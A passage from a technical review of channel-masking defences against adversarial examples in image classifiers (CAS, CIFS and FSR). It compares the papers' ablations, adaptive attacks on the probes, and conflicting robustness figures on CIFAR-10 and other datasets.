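Bai and colleagues use the weights as they are. The weights can exceed 1 or be negative, so CAS doesn't produce a mask in the strict sense of non-negative multipliers. To see the effect in the toy network, suppose that the probe and the final layer both have the weights (1, 0.5, −0.5) for "cat" and (0.2, 0.2, 1) for "dog", and that the image is the attacked cat with activations 2, 1 and 3.

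| Mask | Masked channels | Final "cat" logit | Final "dog" logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2, 1, 3 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| "Cat" column (training) | 2, 0.5, −1.5 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| "Dog" column (test time) | 0.4, 0.2, 3 | −1.0 | 3.12 |

In training, the mask reverses the sign of the third channel. The final layer also gives that channel a negative weight for "cat", so the two negatives cancel and evidence against a cat counts as evidence for one. At test time, the attack has already made the probe predict "dog". The mask then shrinks the two channels that support "cat" and keeps the one that supports "dog". This widens the wrong class's margin from 2.6 to 4.12.

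The example also shows that using the true label in training can leak the label to the final layer through the mask. If the final layer has the same weights as the probe, the logit of the true class after masking is Σ_c w²_{y,c} · a_c, which can't be negative because ReLU has already removed negative activations. A training image labelled "cat" might have activations 0, 0 and 3, which contain evidence only for "dog". After masking, the final logits are 0.75 for "cat" and −1.5 for "dog", so the final layer still classifies the image as "cat".

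A trained network may not develop identical weights in both places, but it can use the shortcut, and at test time the mask carries the probe's guess instead. The final layer should then tend to repeat that guess. Bai and colleagues observe that a module near the end of the network makes very similar predictions to the final layer. They find this reassuring because the probe held up well in their tests, but Yan and colleagues later found that under an attack aimed at the probe, the network was less robust with CAS than without it.

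Since the mask is useful only if the probe is accurate, Bai and colleagues train both together. With S modules in the network, the loss for an attacked image x′ is

L = CE(p(x′), y) + (β/S) · Σ_s CE(p̂^s(x′), y)

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, p is the final prediction and p̂^s is the prediction of the probe in module s. The constant β sets how much the probes count. PGD computes the training images by increasing this joint loss, so the attack targets the probes as well as the final prediction.

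CAS adds a mask, an extra classifier and an extra loss term to an ordinary network. To separate their effects, Bai and colleagues trained a version that kept the extra classifier and its loss but left out the mask. All figures are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 84.27% | 46.50% |
| With probe, no mask | 83.42% | 44.20% |
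| With probe and mask | 86.79% | 48.88% |

The probe alone made the network slightly worse, so the extra loss term can't explain the improvement. The multiplication raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 4.68 percentage points over the probe-only version and by 2.38 points over plain adversarial training. This comparison controls well for the training procedure, but it doesn't rule out that the mask merely made PGD-20 less effective.

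CAS also raised the clean accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-18 from 92.75% to 94.56%. Bai and colleagues attribute this to better features. In two-dimensional plots of the penultimate layer, images of the same class lie closer together with CAS, and different classes lie further apart. Across values of β from 0 to 20, networks trained with larger values were generally more robust, particularly against C&W.

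### Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection

Yan and colleagues object that CAS's designers never showed that it suppresses the intended channels. CIFS computes each channel's relevance explicitly and converts it into a non-negative multiplier. The module works in four steps.

A probe A first makes a raw prediction from the layer's output z. The module picks the k classes with the highest raw logits, a set T. It then computes the relevance of each channel c as the gradient of their sum:

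g_c = ∂/∂δ_c Σ_{i∈T} A_i(z + δ), evaluated at δ = 0.

Here δ adds the same small amount δ_c to every position in channel c's feature map, so g_c measures how much the combined score of the selected classes rises when the whole channel becomes slightly more active. In the third step, a mask function turns each relevance g_c into a multiplier m_c. Finally, the module applies the mask and passes the channels on.

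The main version uses k = 2, so the true class is usually among those scored even if the probe's first choice is wrong. During training, Yan and colleagues replace the probe's first choice with the true label and leave the other class unchanged. The mask therefore depends on the label here too, though only in combination with a second class.

### Why use a probe?

One could also compute relevances from the network's actual later layers. The image would pass through the whole network once to produce logits. One would then differentiate these logits with respect to z, build the mask, and run the later layers again on the masked channels.

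The difficulty arises in training. The final prediction now depends on a gradient, so differentiating the prediction with respect to the weights requires second derivatives. If two layers have masks, the relevances of the earlier layer depend on everything after it, including the later mask, which itself depends on a gradient. Classifying an image then requires second derivatives, and training requires third derivatives. Yan and colleagues expected this to make training less stable.

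A probe takes the place of all the later layers, so its gradient doesn't involve any other mask. The gradient of a linear probe is just its weights, so a channel's relevance is the sum of the probe's weights on that channel for the k chosen classes.

CIFS and CAS are closely related. With a linear probe and k = 1, CIFS would score a channel by its weight for the predicted class, which is the number CAS uses as a multiplier. CIFS instead uses k = 2 and passes the scores through a mask function. The drawback of using a probe is that the relevances describe the probe's prediction, and the final prediction may depend on the channels differently.

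A linear probe can therefore produce only a limited set of masks. With ten classes and k = 2, there are 45 pairs of classes, so there are 45 masks. The mask changes only when a change to the image alters the pair. As with other masks that change in jumps, an attacker can't use the gradient of the final prediction to work out how to change it, so a serious test of CIFS has to attack the probes as well. A probe with a hidden layer can produce more masks, because its gradient also depends on which hidden units are active.

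The extra computation is modest. On CIFAR-10, one epoch of adversarial training took 172 seconds with CIFS and 166 seconds without it.

Yan and colleagues train the probes and the backbone with the loss

ℓ_β = (1/(1+β)) · CE(p, y) + (β/((1+β)·n)) · Σ_l CE(p^l, y)

where n is the number of modules and p^l is the raw prediction of the probe at layer l. They set β equal to n. With two modules, β is 2, and the final prediction and each of the two probes contribute one third of the loss. As in CAS, the training attack tries to increase the joint loss.

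### Turning relevance into a multiplier

Yan and colleagues compared three mask functions. All of them give a larger multiplier to a channel with higher relevance:

- sigmoid: m_c = 1/(1 + exp(−α·g_c)), with α = 10
- softplus: m_c = (1/α)·log(1 + exp(α·g_c)), with α = 5
- softmax: m_c = exp(g_c/T)/Σ_j exp(g_j/T), with T = 1 (T is a constant called the temperature)

Suppose three channels have relevances of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5, and activations of 2, 1 and 3. The last column gives the robust accuracy that Yan and colleagues measured under PGD-20 for a ResNet-18 with each function.

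| Mask function | Multipliers | Masked activations | PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 46.64% |
| Sigmoid | 1.00, 0.88, 0.01 | 2.00, 0.88, 0.02 | 49.87% |
| Softplus | 1.00, 0.26, 0.02 | 2.00, 0.26, 0.05 | 50.38% |
| Softmax | 0.60, 0.27, 0.13 | 1.20, 0.27, 0.40 | 51.23% |

The sigmoid leaves the two supporting channels nearly unchanged and removes the third. Softplus also removes the third channel, but it scales the other two roughly in proportion to their relevance.

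Softmax still passes 13% of the third channel's activation here, and because the attack has inflated that activation, the channel's output of 0.40 is higher than the second channel's 0.27. Softmax multipliers always add up to 1, so their absolute size depends on the number of channels. Later layers can compensate for a common factor, so the ratios between multipliers matter more. The ratio between two channels is exp((g_a − g_b)/T). With T = 1, the gap of 1.5 between the highest and lowest relevance gives a ratio of only 4.5, and a ratio of 100 would require a gap of 4.6. Reducing T to 0.2 would change the three multipliers to 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0005.

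Yet softmax gave the highest robust accuracy. Much of the suppression apparently comes from the backbone adapting to the mask during training. Yan and colleagues plotted the trained networks' activations and final-layer weights for clean and attacked images of aeroplanes. Without CIFS, channels with low or negative weights were clearly active. With the sigmoid, activations in most of these channels fell below 0.05, on a scale where the most active channel is 1. With softplus and softmax, the network came to rely on a few channels with large weights. Most of the others had weights near zero, and with softmax they were usually inactive.

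About 70% of the improvement over the unmasked network appears with the sigmoid alone, which fits the hypothesis that suppressing opposing channels helps. The evidence for scaling channels according to relevance is the further gains from softplus and softmax, which are 0.51 and 1.36 percentage points. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so sampling error alone is about half a point for each figure, and Yan and colleagues don't report variation between training runs. The ranking of the three functions is therefore less certain than their improvement over the unmasked network.

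Softmax also raised robust accuracy from 16.7% to 22.3% for cats and from 25.5% to 28.8% for deer. The gain for cats was slightly larger than the average gain over all images, but their robust accuracy was still far below the unmasked network's 69.0% for automobiles.

Yan and colleagues consider both hypotheses confirmed, but concede that they can explain only intuitively why adjusting channels helps. They also suggest that CIFS reduces redundancy in the network. This mechanism would differ from removing the attacker's signal, and it would fit their observation that part of the gain comes from a reduction in robust overfitting late in training.

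Both modules multiply every position in a channel's feature map by the same value. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) notes that channel-level methods scale channels this way and proposes scaling individual activations instead.

### Where to put the modules and how to train the probes

Both groups found that their modules work best near the end of the network. Bai and colleagues divide ResNet-18 into four blocks and Yan and colleagues divide it into eight, so the positions in the table don't correspond exactly.

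| Module | Position | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (Bai and colleagues) | – | 84.27% | 46.50% |
| CAS | Block 2 of 4 | 71.89% | 40.26% |
| CAS | Block 3 of 4 | 83.05% | 47.84% |
| CAS | Block 4 of 4 | 86.79% | 48.88% |
| CAS | Blocks 3 and 4 | 83.77% | 48.27% |
| None (Yan and colleagues) | – | 84.56% | 46.62% |
| CIFS | Second-last block | 82.62% | 47.22% |
| CIFS | Last block | 84.02% | 48.45% |
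| CIFS | Last two blocks | 83.86% | 51.23% |

Applying CAS in the second of the four blocks reduced clean accuracy by more than 12 percentage points and robust accuracy by more than 6. Bai and colleagues explain that channels in shallow layers are less closely related to the classes, so a probe there can't estimate their importance well. A mask based on these poor estimates suppresses useful channels.

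CIFS worked better with two modules than with one, but CAS did not. A CIFS module in the last block alone raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 1.83 points, and one in the second-last block alone raised it by 0.60, while using both raised it by 4.61. Yan and colleagues suggest that the modules refine the features progressively. For CAS, adding a module in block 3 to the one in block 4 lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-20.

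The type of probe mattered mainly for clean images. Yan and colleagues always used a linear probe in the last block, but in the second-last block they compared a linear probe with a two-layer one. Switching from the linear to the two-layer probe barely changed robust accuracy under PGD-20 (51.32% to 51.23%), but clean accuracy rose from 81.52% to 83.86%. They reason that a straight boundary can't separate the classes well at this depth, so a linear probe makes more mistakes.

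CIFS was more sensitive to β, which determines how the training loss divides between the probes and the final prediction.

| β | Share of loss on final prediction | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91% | 75.22% | 48.10% |
| 1 | 50% | 82.34% | 50.50% |
| 2 | 33% | 83.86% | 51.23% |
| 10 | 9% | 82.97% | 49.34% |
| 100 | 1% | 75.41% | 45.00% |

With β = 0.1, the probes' loss has little weight in training, so their predictions are unreliable and the masks select the wrong channels. With β = 100, the probes account for almost the entire loss, and the layers that make the final prediction receive little training. Robust accuracy is then lower than the 46.62% of the network without CIFS. Clean accuracy drops by about 9 points at both extremes.

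The unmasked network has the same CIFAR-10 scores in these comparisons as in the main results, so if Yan and colleagues chose the settings from these comparisons, the headline figure for CIFS is slightly optimistic. The comparisons also lack the control that Bai and colleagues ran for CAS, a network with trained probes but no mask. That network did worse than plain adversarial training, so the probes' loss is unlikely to explain CIFS's gain. But CIFS uses two probes and weights the loss differently, so the CAS result may not carry over.

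## What happens when the attack targets the mask?

CAS and CIFS derive their multipliers from a probe's prediction, and an attacker who controls the image can change that prediction. Yan and colleagues therefore attacked the probes as well as the final output. Under their strongest attack, a ResNet-18 with CAS was less robust than the same network without a mask, while CIFS still improved robustness by about 4 percentage points.

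### How fooling the probe fools the network

In a simple example, a layer has two channels. Channel 1 supports class A and channel 2 supports class B. The probe predicts the class whose channel is more active, and the mask keeps that channel and sets the other to zero. The final layer then multiplies channel 1 by 1.1 to get the logit for A and uses channel 2 unchanged as the logit for B.

An image of class A has activations of 1.0 and 0.9, and the attacker can move each activation by up to 0.06.

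| Activations | Probe predicts | Logits for A and B without mask | Logits for A and B with mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, 0.9 (original) | A | 1.10, 0.90 | 1.10, 0 |
| 0.94, 0.90 | A | 1.03, 0.90 | 1.03, 0 |
| 0.94, 0.96 | B | 1.03, 0.96 | 0, 0.96 |

In the last row, the probe makes a narrow mistake and the mask deletes all the evidence for A. The final layer would still have chosen A without the mask, so the attacker only had to fool the probe.

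An ordinary attack can easily miss this. PGD follows the gradient of the final loss, and on the original image the mask multiplies channel 2 by zero. A small change to channel 2 then has no effect on the final logits, so its gradient is zero too. PGD lowers channel 1, arrives at the second row and stops at the limit with the prediction intact. The gradient of the probe's loss is non-zero for both channels, and following it leads straight to the third row. (A real attacker changes pixels rather than activations, but the gradient has to pass through the same masked layer.)

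The mask also increases the gap between the two logits on the original image from 0.2 to 1.1. The network looks far more confident, although a smaller perturbation is now enough to fool it.

### Letting the attacker choose the weight

Yan and colleagues attack a network by increasing the joint loss they use to train CIFS, but the attacker chooses β_atk, the weight on the probes. At 0 the attack targets only the final prediction, and larger values shift it towards the probes. They tried 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 10, 100 and infinity. At infinity the attack targets only the probes, and they ran it against both together and then each one separately.

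The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD-100. All the networks had adversarial training, and the one without a mask reached 44.72%.

| Target of the attack | CAS | CIFS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final prediction only (β_atk = 0) | 88.24% | 49.94% |
| β_atk = 0.1 | 62.40% | 49.42% |
| β_atk = 1 | 56.02% | 48.74% |
| β_atk = 2 | 50.62% | 48.79% |
| β_atk = 10 | 47.70% | 48.70% |
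| β_atk = 100 | 46.74% | 48.80% |
| Both probes only | 46.55% | 48.82% |
| First probe only | 43.22% | 52.82% |
| Second probe only | 87.72% | 50.03% |

CAS's accuracy under attack, 88.24%, is higher than its clean accuracy of 86.73%. At least 151 of the 10,000 test images must have gone from wrong to right under the attack. Leaving the images unchanged would have caused more errors, so this figure can't measure robustness.

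Negative multipliers may be part of the reason. In the toy network of the earlier sections, the third channel counts against "cat", and the CAS mask for "cat" reverses its sign. The attacker therefore reduces the third channel to lower the final "cat" logit, but this also increases the probe's confidence in "cat". Suppose the attack reduces the clean cat photo's activations from 2, 1 and 1 to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The final layer's margin for "cat" falls from 2.5 to 1.65, but the probe's margin rises from 0.4 to 0.6, which makes the mask harder to switch. This shows how correct predictions can survive the attack, but it doesn't explain why wrong ones became right.

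The two probes may differ so much because the first receives features that no mask has changed, so the gradient of its loss is that of an ordinary network. The second receives features that the first mask has already multiplied, so attacking it runs into the same problem as attacking the final prediction. This would also explain why attacking both probes did less damage to CAS than attacking the first alone.

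CAS beats the plain network in eight of the nine rows, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that it fails only when the attack concentrates entirely on its modules. But robust accuracy is meant to measure the worst case, and an attacker can choose the one setting that works. CAS also fell below the plain network on SVHN (43.75% against 45.81%) and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures (59.51% against 60.99%).

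Yan and colleagues' results at a weight of 2 suggest that their copy of CAS was not poorly trained. Its accuracy was 49.76% under PGD-20 and 54.94% under C&W, close to the 48.88% and 53.33% that Bai and colleagues had reported for their own network under the combined loss. When the attack targeted the first probe, the copy's accuracy fell to 45.29% under PGD-20 and 44.18% under C&W.

The copy did differ in having two modules, whereas Bai and colleagues' main ResNet-18 results come from one module in the last block. A second module in an earlier block gives the attacker another probe to fool, which is probably less accurate. The evidence against CAS is therefore strongest for the two-module version.

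### What the designers of CAS had tested

Bai and colleagues knew that a wrong prediction by the probe could harm the final result. Their white-box attacks used the same combined loss as training, with the same weight. They also attacked the module alone and measured 47.99% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 46.50% for plain adversarial training. Yan and colleagues' attack on the first probe gave the opposite ranking, with 45.29% for the defended model and 46.62% for plain adversarial training. The disagreement may come from the number of modules or the length of training, which was 200 epochs for one group and 120 for the other.

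Some of Bai and colleagues' results already indicated that the combined loss was a poor choice for the attacker. They tried Margin Decomposition, an attack designed for networks in which one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than another.

| Training | Without CAS | CAS, combined loss | CAS, module's loss only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 43.35% | 49.56% | 46.27% |
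| TRADES | 48.47% | 55.53% | 53.51% |
| MART | 46.99% | 55.75% | 49.89% |

In all three rows, the attack became stronger when it stopped targeting the final prediction. For plain adversarial training, this reduced CAS's apparent gain from 6.2 to 2.9 percentage points. CAS still performed better, but the main white-box results, which used the combined loss, probably overstated its benefit.

The C&W results are stranger. A network trained with TRADES and CAS kept 67.17% accuracy under C&W, which takes many steps, and 65.21% under FGSM, which takes one. Without CAS, the figures were 50.90% and 63.68%, so C&W was much the stronger attack, as expected. Bai and colleagues explain that CAS enlarges the margins between classes, which makes margin-based attacks less likely to succeed. That may well be true, but a many-step attack that does less damage than a single step has missed adversarial examples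 that exist. The two-channel mask also enlarged the margin, yet it made the network easier to fool.

The largest gain came in a black-box test with NAttack, which searches for a perturbation by querying the network and needs no gradients. With up to 20,000 queries per image, accuracy on 1,000 images was 45.05% for the adversarially trained network and 83.32% for the same kind of network with CAS. Bai and colleagues attribute the gain to NAttack's margin-based objective, which channel suppression blocks. But their own PGD-20 had already reduced the CAS network to 48.88%, so NAttack missed many adversarial examples. Avoiding gradients doesn't help much if the attacker still measures the wrong loss. In the two-channel example, queries that return only the final logits would not show that raising channel 2 brings the mask closer to switching.

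They also ran the gradient-averaging attacks that had broken SAP and k-WTA on their own copies of those defences and on CAS. Accuracy fell to 19.98% for SAP and 16.72% for k-WTA, but CAS kept 56.47% and 53.20% under the two attacks. However, CAS has no randomness to average away, and both attacks did less damage to it than plain PGD-20. They were therefore a poor test of CAS, even though they were adaptive for SAP and k-WTA.

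As further evidence against gradient masking, Bai and colleagues show that accuracy under PGD-20 falls steadily as the perturbation limit rises, from 79.15% at 2/255 to 2.48% at 32/255. A defence whose accuracy did not fall would be suspect, but the fall shows only that the attack works to some extent. A better attack could still reduce accuracy further at each limit.

Bai and colleagues revised their paper in January 2022, after Yan and colleagues had published their results. The abstract still states that CAS can further improve the robustness of existing defences. Yan disagreed again in his thesis later that year, writing that there is "no guarantee" that CAS makes a network more robust.

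### How CIFS held up

The lowest figure for CIFS in the weights table is 48.70%, almost 4 points above the plain network. CIFS also scored higher than the plain network on the larger WideResNet-28-10 (51.51% against 47.08%), on SVHN (47.49% against 45.81%) and on Fashion-MNIST (65.50% against 60.99%).

The choice of weight made little difference. Attacking only the final prediction gave a result within 1.3 points of the lowest, whereas the gap for CAS was 45 points. Gradients evidently pass through the CIFS mask well enough to guide PGD. This fits the design, because softmax multipliers are always positive, so every channel keeps some influence on the final logits and none changes sign.

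The 48.70% is still an upper bound, because Yan and colleagues chose the single weight that did the most damage across the whole test set. Different weights may work on different images, so an attacker who tried every setting on each image could push accuracy lower. AutoAttack scores its component attacks in this stricter way, image by image.

The gain also depends on when training stops. These figures come from the last epoch, by which time robust overfitting had made the plain network less robust. Yan and colleagues also report results from each network's most robust epoch.

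| PGD-100 on CIFAR-10 | Best epoch | Last epoch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, no mask | 49.47% | 44.72% |
| ResNet-18 with CAS | 45.69% | 43.22% |
| ResNet-18 with CIFS | 49.76% | 48.70% |
| WideResNet-28-10, no mask | 54.17% | 47.08% |
| WideResNet-28-10 with CIFS | 52.03% | 51.51% |

At the best epoch, CIFS improves ResNet-18 by only 0.3 points and makes WideResNet-28-10 worse by 2.1. Most of its benefit at the end of training therefore seems to be protection against overfitting, which stopping earlier also avoids. The CIFS paper suggests that the larger network does worse because suppressing channels reduces its capacity. CAS compares less well with the plain network at the best epoch than at the last, trailing it by almost 4 points.

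### Scoring one class or two

CIFS usually scores channels by their relevance to the probe's two most likely classes (k = 2). Yan and colleagues compared this with using one and three classes under PGD-20. They attacked the probe and checked whether its prediction and the network's final prediction stayed correct. Then they ran the full adaptive attack.

| Classes scored | Clean accuracy | Probe attacked: probe's accuracy | Probe attacked: final accuracy | Adaptive attack: final accuracy |
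| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1 | 87.63% | 47.24% | 47.24% | 47.24% |
| k = 2 | 83.86% | 48.72% | 54.96% | 51.23% |
| k = 3 | 83.49% | 47.59% | 55.39% | 49.91% |

With k = 1, all three figures are the same. Once the probe was wrong, the final prediction was wrong too, and the attacker gained nothing by targeting the rest of the network. One would expect this if the later layers had learned to repeat the probe's choice. They could learn this because, with k = 1, the true label alone determines the mask during training, as in CAS.

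With k = 2, the later layers corrected the probe more often than they introduced errors, so the final prediction was about 6 percentage points more accurate than the probe's on the test images. The two-channel example shows how this can happen. It has only two classes, so a mask with k = 2 supports both and keeps both channels. The probe still ranks B first after the nudge, but the final layer receives 0.94 and 0.96 and correctly chooses A. With ten classes, the mask stops supporting the right class only if the attack pushes that class out of the probe's top two.

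Pushing the true class out of the top few is harder than pushing it out of first place. In the plain adversarially trained network under PGD-20, the true class had the highest logit for 46.62% of the images, was in the top two for 71.71% and was in the top three for 81.60%. Yan and colleagues also note that wrong predictions usually stay within a broad group such as animals, so an image of a cat that the probe classifies as a dog may keep many useful channels. Scoring more classes also lets in more irrelevant channels, which is how they explain the lower result under adaptive attack with k = 3.

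Almost all of the benefit of CIFS depends on the second class. Robust accuracy is 0.6 points above the plain network's 46.62% with k = 1, and 4.6 points above it with k = 2. Clean accuracy falls by 3.8 points.

The 71.71% comes from an attack that did not need to push the true class into third place, since second place is enough to cause a mistake in a network without a mask. Against CIFS, an attacker would have reason to go further and could raise two wrong classes in the probe at once, so that the mask supports both of them and not the right one. Yan and colleagues' attacks are designed to make each probe wrong, which they can do by raising one wrong class, and none specifically targets the top two. Their figures for k = 2 may therefore overstate the defence's robustness.

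They conclude that the attacker has to search exhaustively for a suitable loss, which makes CIFS safer. Their figures don't support this. The 54.96% is the same as their result for attacking only the first of the two probes. Attacking both, with no weight on the final prediction, gives 51.45%, and every weight from 0.1 to 100 gives between 51.23% and 51.41%. An attacker who picked almost any of these settings would come within a quarter of a point of the best one.

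### AutoAttack results from both groups

Both groups also ran AutoAttack, and they disagree about CAS. The figures are for the last epoch.

| Test | No mask | CAS | CIFS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bai and colleagues, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 41.90% | 44.74% | – |
| Yan and colleagues, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 44.00% | 42.70% | 46.20% |
| Yan and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 | 47.20% | 46.55% | 49.75% |
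| Yan and colleagues, ResNet-18 on SVHN | 40.60% | 39.30% | 42.10% |

Bai and colleagues take their result as proof that the improvement is real and does not come from misleading gradients. At the best checkpoint, however, the gain from CAS shrinks from 2.8 to 0.8 points for adversarial training, and for TRADES it is 0.1 points (48.40% with CAS and 48.28% without).

Yan and colleagues used one version of PGD and the black-box Square Attack, which are two of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Because Square Attack needs many queries, they tested only 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, 200 from each class. Each figure therefore has a sampling error of about 1.1 points, so CAS's 1.3-point deficit on ResNet-18 could be chance, although CAS did worse in all three of their tests. Adding the other two attacks could only lower the figures.

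The low figures for CAS are also puzzling because AutoAttack normally targets only the final output, and PGD-100 aimed at the final output left CAS with 88.24%. Neither group says whether it adapted AutoAttack to include the probes. If they did not, then AutoAttack bypassed the mask in a way that ordinary PGD had not.

On ResNet-18, the advantage of CIFS over the plain network shrinks as the attack gets stronger, from 4.6 points under PGD-20 to 4.0 under PGD-100 and 2.2 under the two AutoAttack components.

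## Is it better to repair or attenuate features than to remove them?

CAS and CIFS try to suppress the channels that an attack exploits. Several later designers argue that this discards evidence for the right class along with the perturbation, so their modules keep the suspect activations and either correct or weaken them. In the designers' own ablations, both options beat removal by only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points under AutoAttack, and none of the comparisons is fair to removal.

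### Do suppressed features still contain useful evidence?

*Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) claims that the activations responsible for a wrong prediction still hold cues to the right one. The claim is based on an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks trained on perturbed images with labels that looked wrong still learned to classify normal images. If networks can learn this from non-robust features, a module that deletes those features must also delete useful information.

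This inference has a gap, because the perturbations in that experiment carried evidence for the class the attacker had chosen. The non-robust features of an attacked cat photo may therefore point firmly to "dog", and they may or may not still contain evidence for "cat". A repair can work only if they do, or if the attacker's effect is predictable. In the second case, a network might learn that evidence for "dog" among suspect activations often means that the photo shows a cat. It could then correct some images without recovering any real feature of the cat.

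*Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) applies the same argument to image frequencies. Perturbations mainly affect high-frequency features, which represent fine detail, and some earlier defences filter these features out. The 2024 method instead passes them through a three-layer convolutional network and adds the result back to the low-frequency features.

### How FSR separates and repairs features

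The module of Kim and colleagues, Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR), works on a layer's output f in two stages. In the separation stage, a small convolutional network called the Separation Net gives every element of f a score r. A mask function turns each score into a multiplier m between 0 and 1, and the mask splits the layer's output into two parts:

f⁺ = m · f and f⁻ = (1 − m) · f

Kim and colleagues call f⁺ the robust feature and f⁻ the non-robust feature. To teach the Separation Net which is which, they attach an auxiliary classifier h, which looks at each part separately, and minimise

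L_sep = CE(h(f⁺), y) + CE(h(f⁻), y′)

where y is the true class and y′ is the wrong class with the highest score in the network's final output. An element should therefore get a high score if it helps h find the right class and a low score if it supports the most likely mistake. The loss also trains the backbone, so it does more than discover which activations are harmful. It rewards the backbone for gathering evidence for the wrong class in f⁻.

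In the recalibration stage, a second small network R takes f⁻ as its input and computes a correction:

f̃⁻ = f⁻ + (1 − m) · R(f⁻)

The loss L_rec = CE(h(f̃⁻), y) then penalises errors that the same auxiliary classifier, h, makes when predicting the true class y from the corrected part, f̃⁻. Both losses have a weight of 1 in the total loss. The module adds f⁺ and f̃⁻ and passes the sum to the later layers.

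Since f⁺ and f⁻ add up to f, this sum simplifies to

f̃ = f + (1 − m) · R(f⁻)

FSR passes on the original output plus a correction, which is weighted most heavily where the multiplier is low. Take an element with an activation of 3 and a multiplier of 0.05. Removal would pass on 0.15. FSR passes on 3 if R outputs 0, and 3 + 0.95 × 2 = 4.9 if R outputs 2. As Kim and colleagues describe it, R ends in a ReLU, which would make its output non-negative. The module could then raise suspect activations but not lower them, so it would have to strengthen the evidence for the right class because it couldn't cancel the evidence for the wrong one.

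The auxiliary classifier is not used at test time, so an attacker cannot change the mask by fooling it, as they can with the probes in CAS and CIFS. An attacker can still try to push FSR's scores in a harmful direction, but none of the attacks Kim and colleagues report includes a loss term for this.

### The Gumbel-softmax mask

A hard mask would separate the two parts most cleanly, but its jumps would block gradients during training and could mislead an attacker's gradients too. Kim and colleagues therefore use the Gumbel-softmax function:

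m = e^{(log σ(r) + g₁)/τ} / (e^{(log σ(r) + g₁)/τ} + e^{(log(1 − σ(r)) + g₂)/τ})

Here σ is the sigmoid function, τ is a temperature, and g₁ and g₂ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, obtained as −log(−log u) with u drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The formula looks complicated, but log σ(r) − log(1 − σ(r)) is just r, so it reduces to

m = σ((r + g₁ − g₂)/τ)

This is an ordinary sigmoid with noise added to the score. With τ = 0.1, the value that Kim and colleagues chose, a score of 0.3 gives a multiplier above 0.5 in 57% of draws, and the multiplier is below 0.1 or above 0.9 in about nine draws in ten. During training, the mask therefore behaves almost like a weighted coin toss, but a small change in the score still changes the multiplier smoothly. The Separation Net has to give an element a score of about 3 to keep it in 95% of draws.

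At test time, Kim and colleagues set both random numbers to the same constant, so the two cancel, leaving m = σ(10r). Yan and colleagues use the same function for the near-binary version of CIFS, but apply it to a relevance instead of a learned score.

A smooth function can still have a slope too small to guide an attack. The slope of σ(10r) is 0.45 at a score of 0.3 but only 0.0005 at a score of 1, so the gradient gives an attacker almost no information about how to switch off an element with that higher score. This affects FSR less than it would a removal mask, because f also reaches the later layers directly.

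Kim and colleagues compared this Gumbel-softmax mask with a hard mask that cuts the normalised score off at 0.5. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.41% with the Gumbel-softmax mask and 44.26% with the hard one. They attribute the difference to better learning and to the absence of gradient masking. Better learning is the more likely explanation, since gradient masking would normally raise measured robustness. A hard cut-off has zero slope almost everywhere, so no learning signal passes through it to the Separation Net unless one substitutes an artificial gradient. Consistent with this, the hard mask scored 46.91% under a combination of four attacks, about the same as a mask that selected elements at random (46.77%).

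Temperatures above and below 0.1 also gave lower robust accuracy. A very low temperature brings back the hard mask, and a high one makes all multipliers similar, so the two parts hardly differ.

### Removal against recalibration in FSR

Kim and colleagues tested what each part contributes by passing only some of the trained network's features to its later layers. "Ensemble" in the table is the share of images the network still classifies correctly under every one of FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and C&W.

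| Features passed on | Ensemble | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f⁻, the non-robust part | 33.11% | 28.39% |
| f̃⁻, the same part after recalibration | 46.93% | 44.52% |
| f⁺, the robust part (removal) | 47.89% | 45.82% |
| f⁺ + f̃⁻ (full FSR) | 48.34% | 46.41% |

The non-robust part alone leads to the right class for 28.39% of images, almost three times the rate of guessing, even though training had pushed it towards the wrong class. This is the best direct evidence that suspect activations retain something useful. Recalibration raises the figure by 16 percentage points.

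But most of what the repaired part recovers is already present in f⁺. Adding the repaired part to the robust part corrects only a further 0.59% of images, or 59 out of 10,000. The table also omits the obvious control, f itself. FSR's output is f plus a correction, so passing f on without the correction would show whether the 0.59 points come from the repair or from not deleting anything.

Kim and colleagues also classified images by comparing their features with those of unperturbed images, using a similarity-weighted vote among the nearest neighbours. With five neighbours, the vote was correct for 66.21% of images using f⁺ and 70.91% using the full FSR output. With 20 neighbours, the figures were 61.58% and 65.88%. The advantage of the repaired features is much larger here than in the network's own predictions, perhaps because the final layers had learned to rely mostly on f⁺.

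In another test they left out one stage altogether.

| Version | Ensemble | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training, no module | 45.51% | 44.11% |
| FSR without recalibration | 47.32% | 44.96% |
| FSR without separation | 47.60% | 45.47% |
| Full FSR | 48.34% | 46.41% |

The version without recalibration passes on only f⁺, as in the removal row of the previous table, but it scores 44.96% instead of 45.82%. The two figures must come from different networks, which implies that Kim and colleagues trained this version separately. If so, removal scores 1.45 points lower than repair when the network can adapt to removal during training.

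A network that was trained with recalibration and then had the repaired features removed did better than one that had never had them. More than half of the 1.45 points therefore seems to come from recalibration's effect on training, and the rest from using the repaired features at test time.

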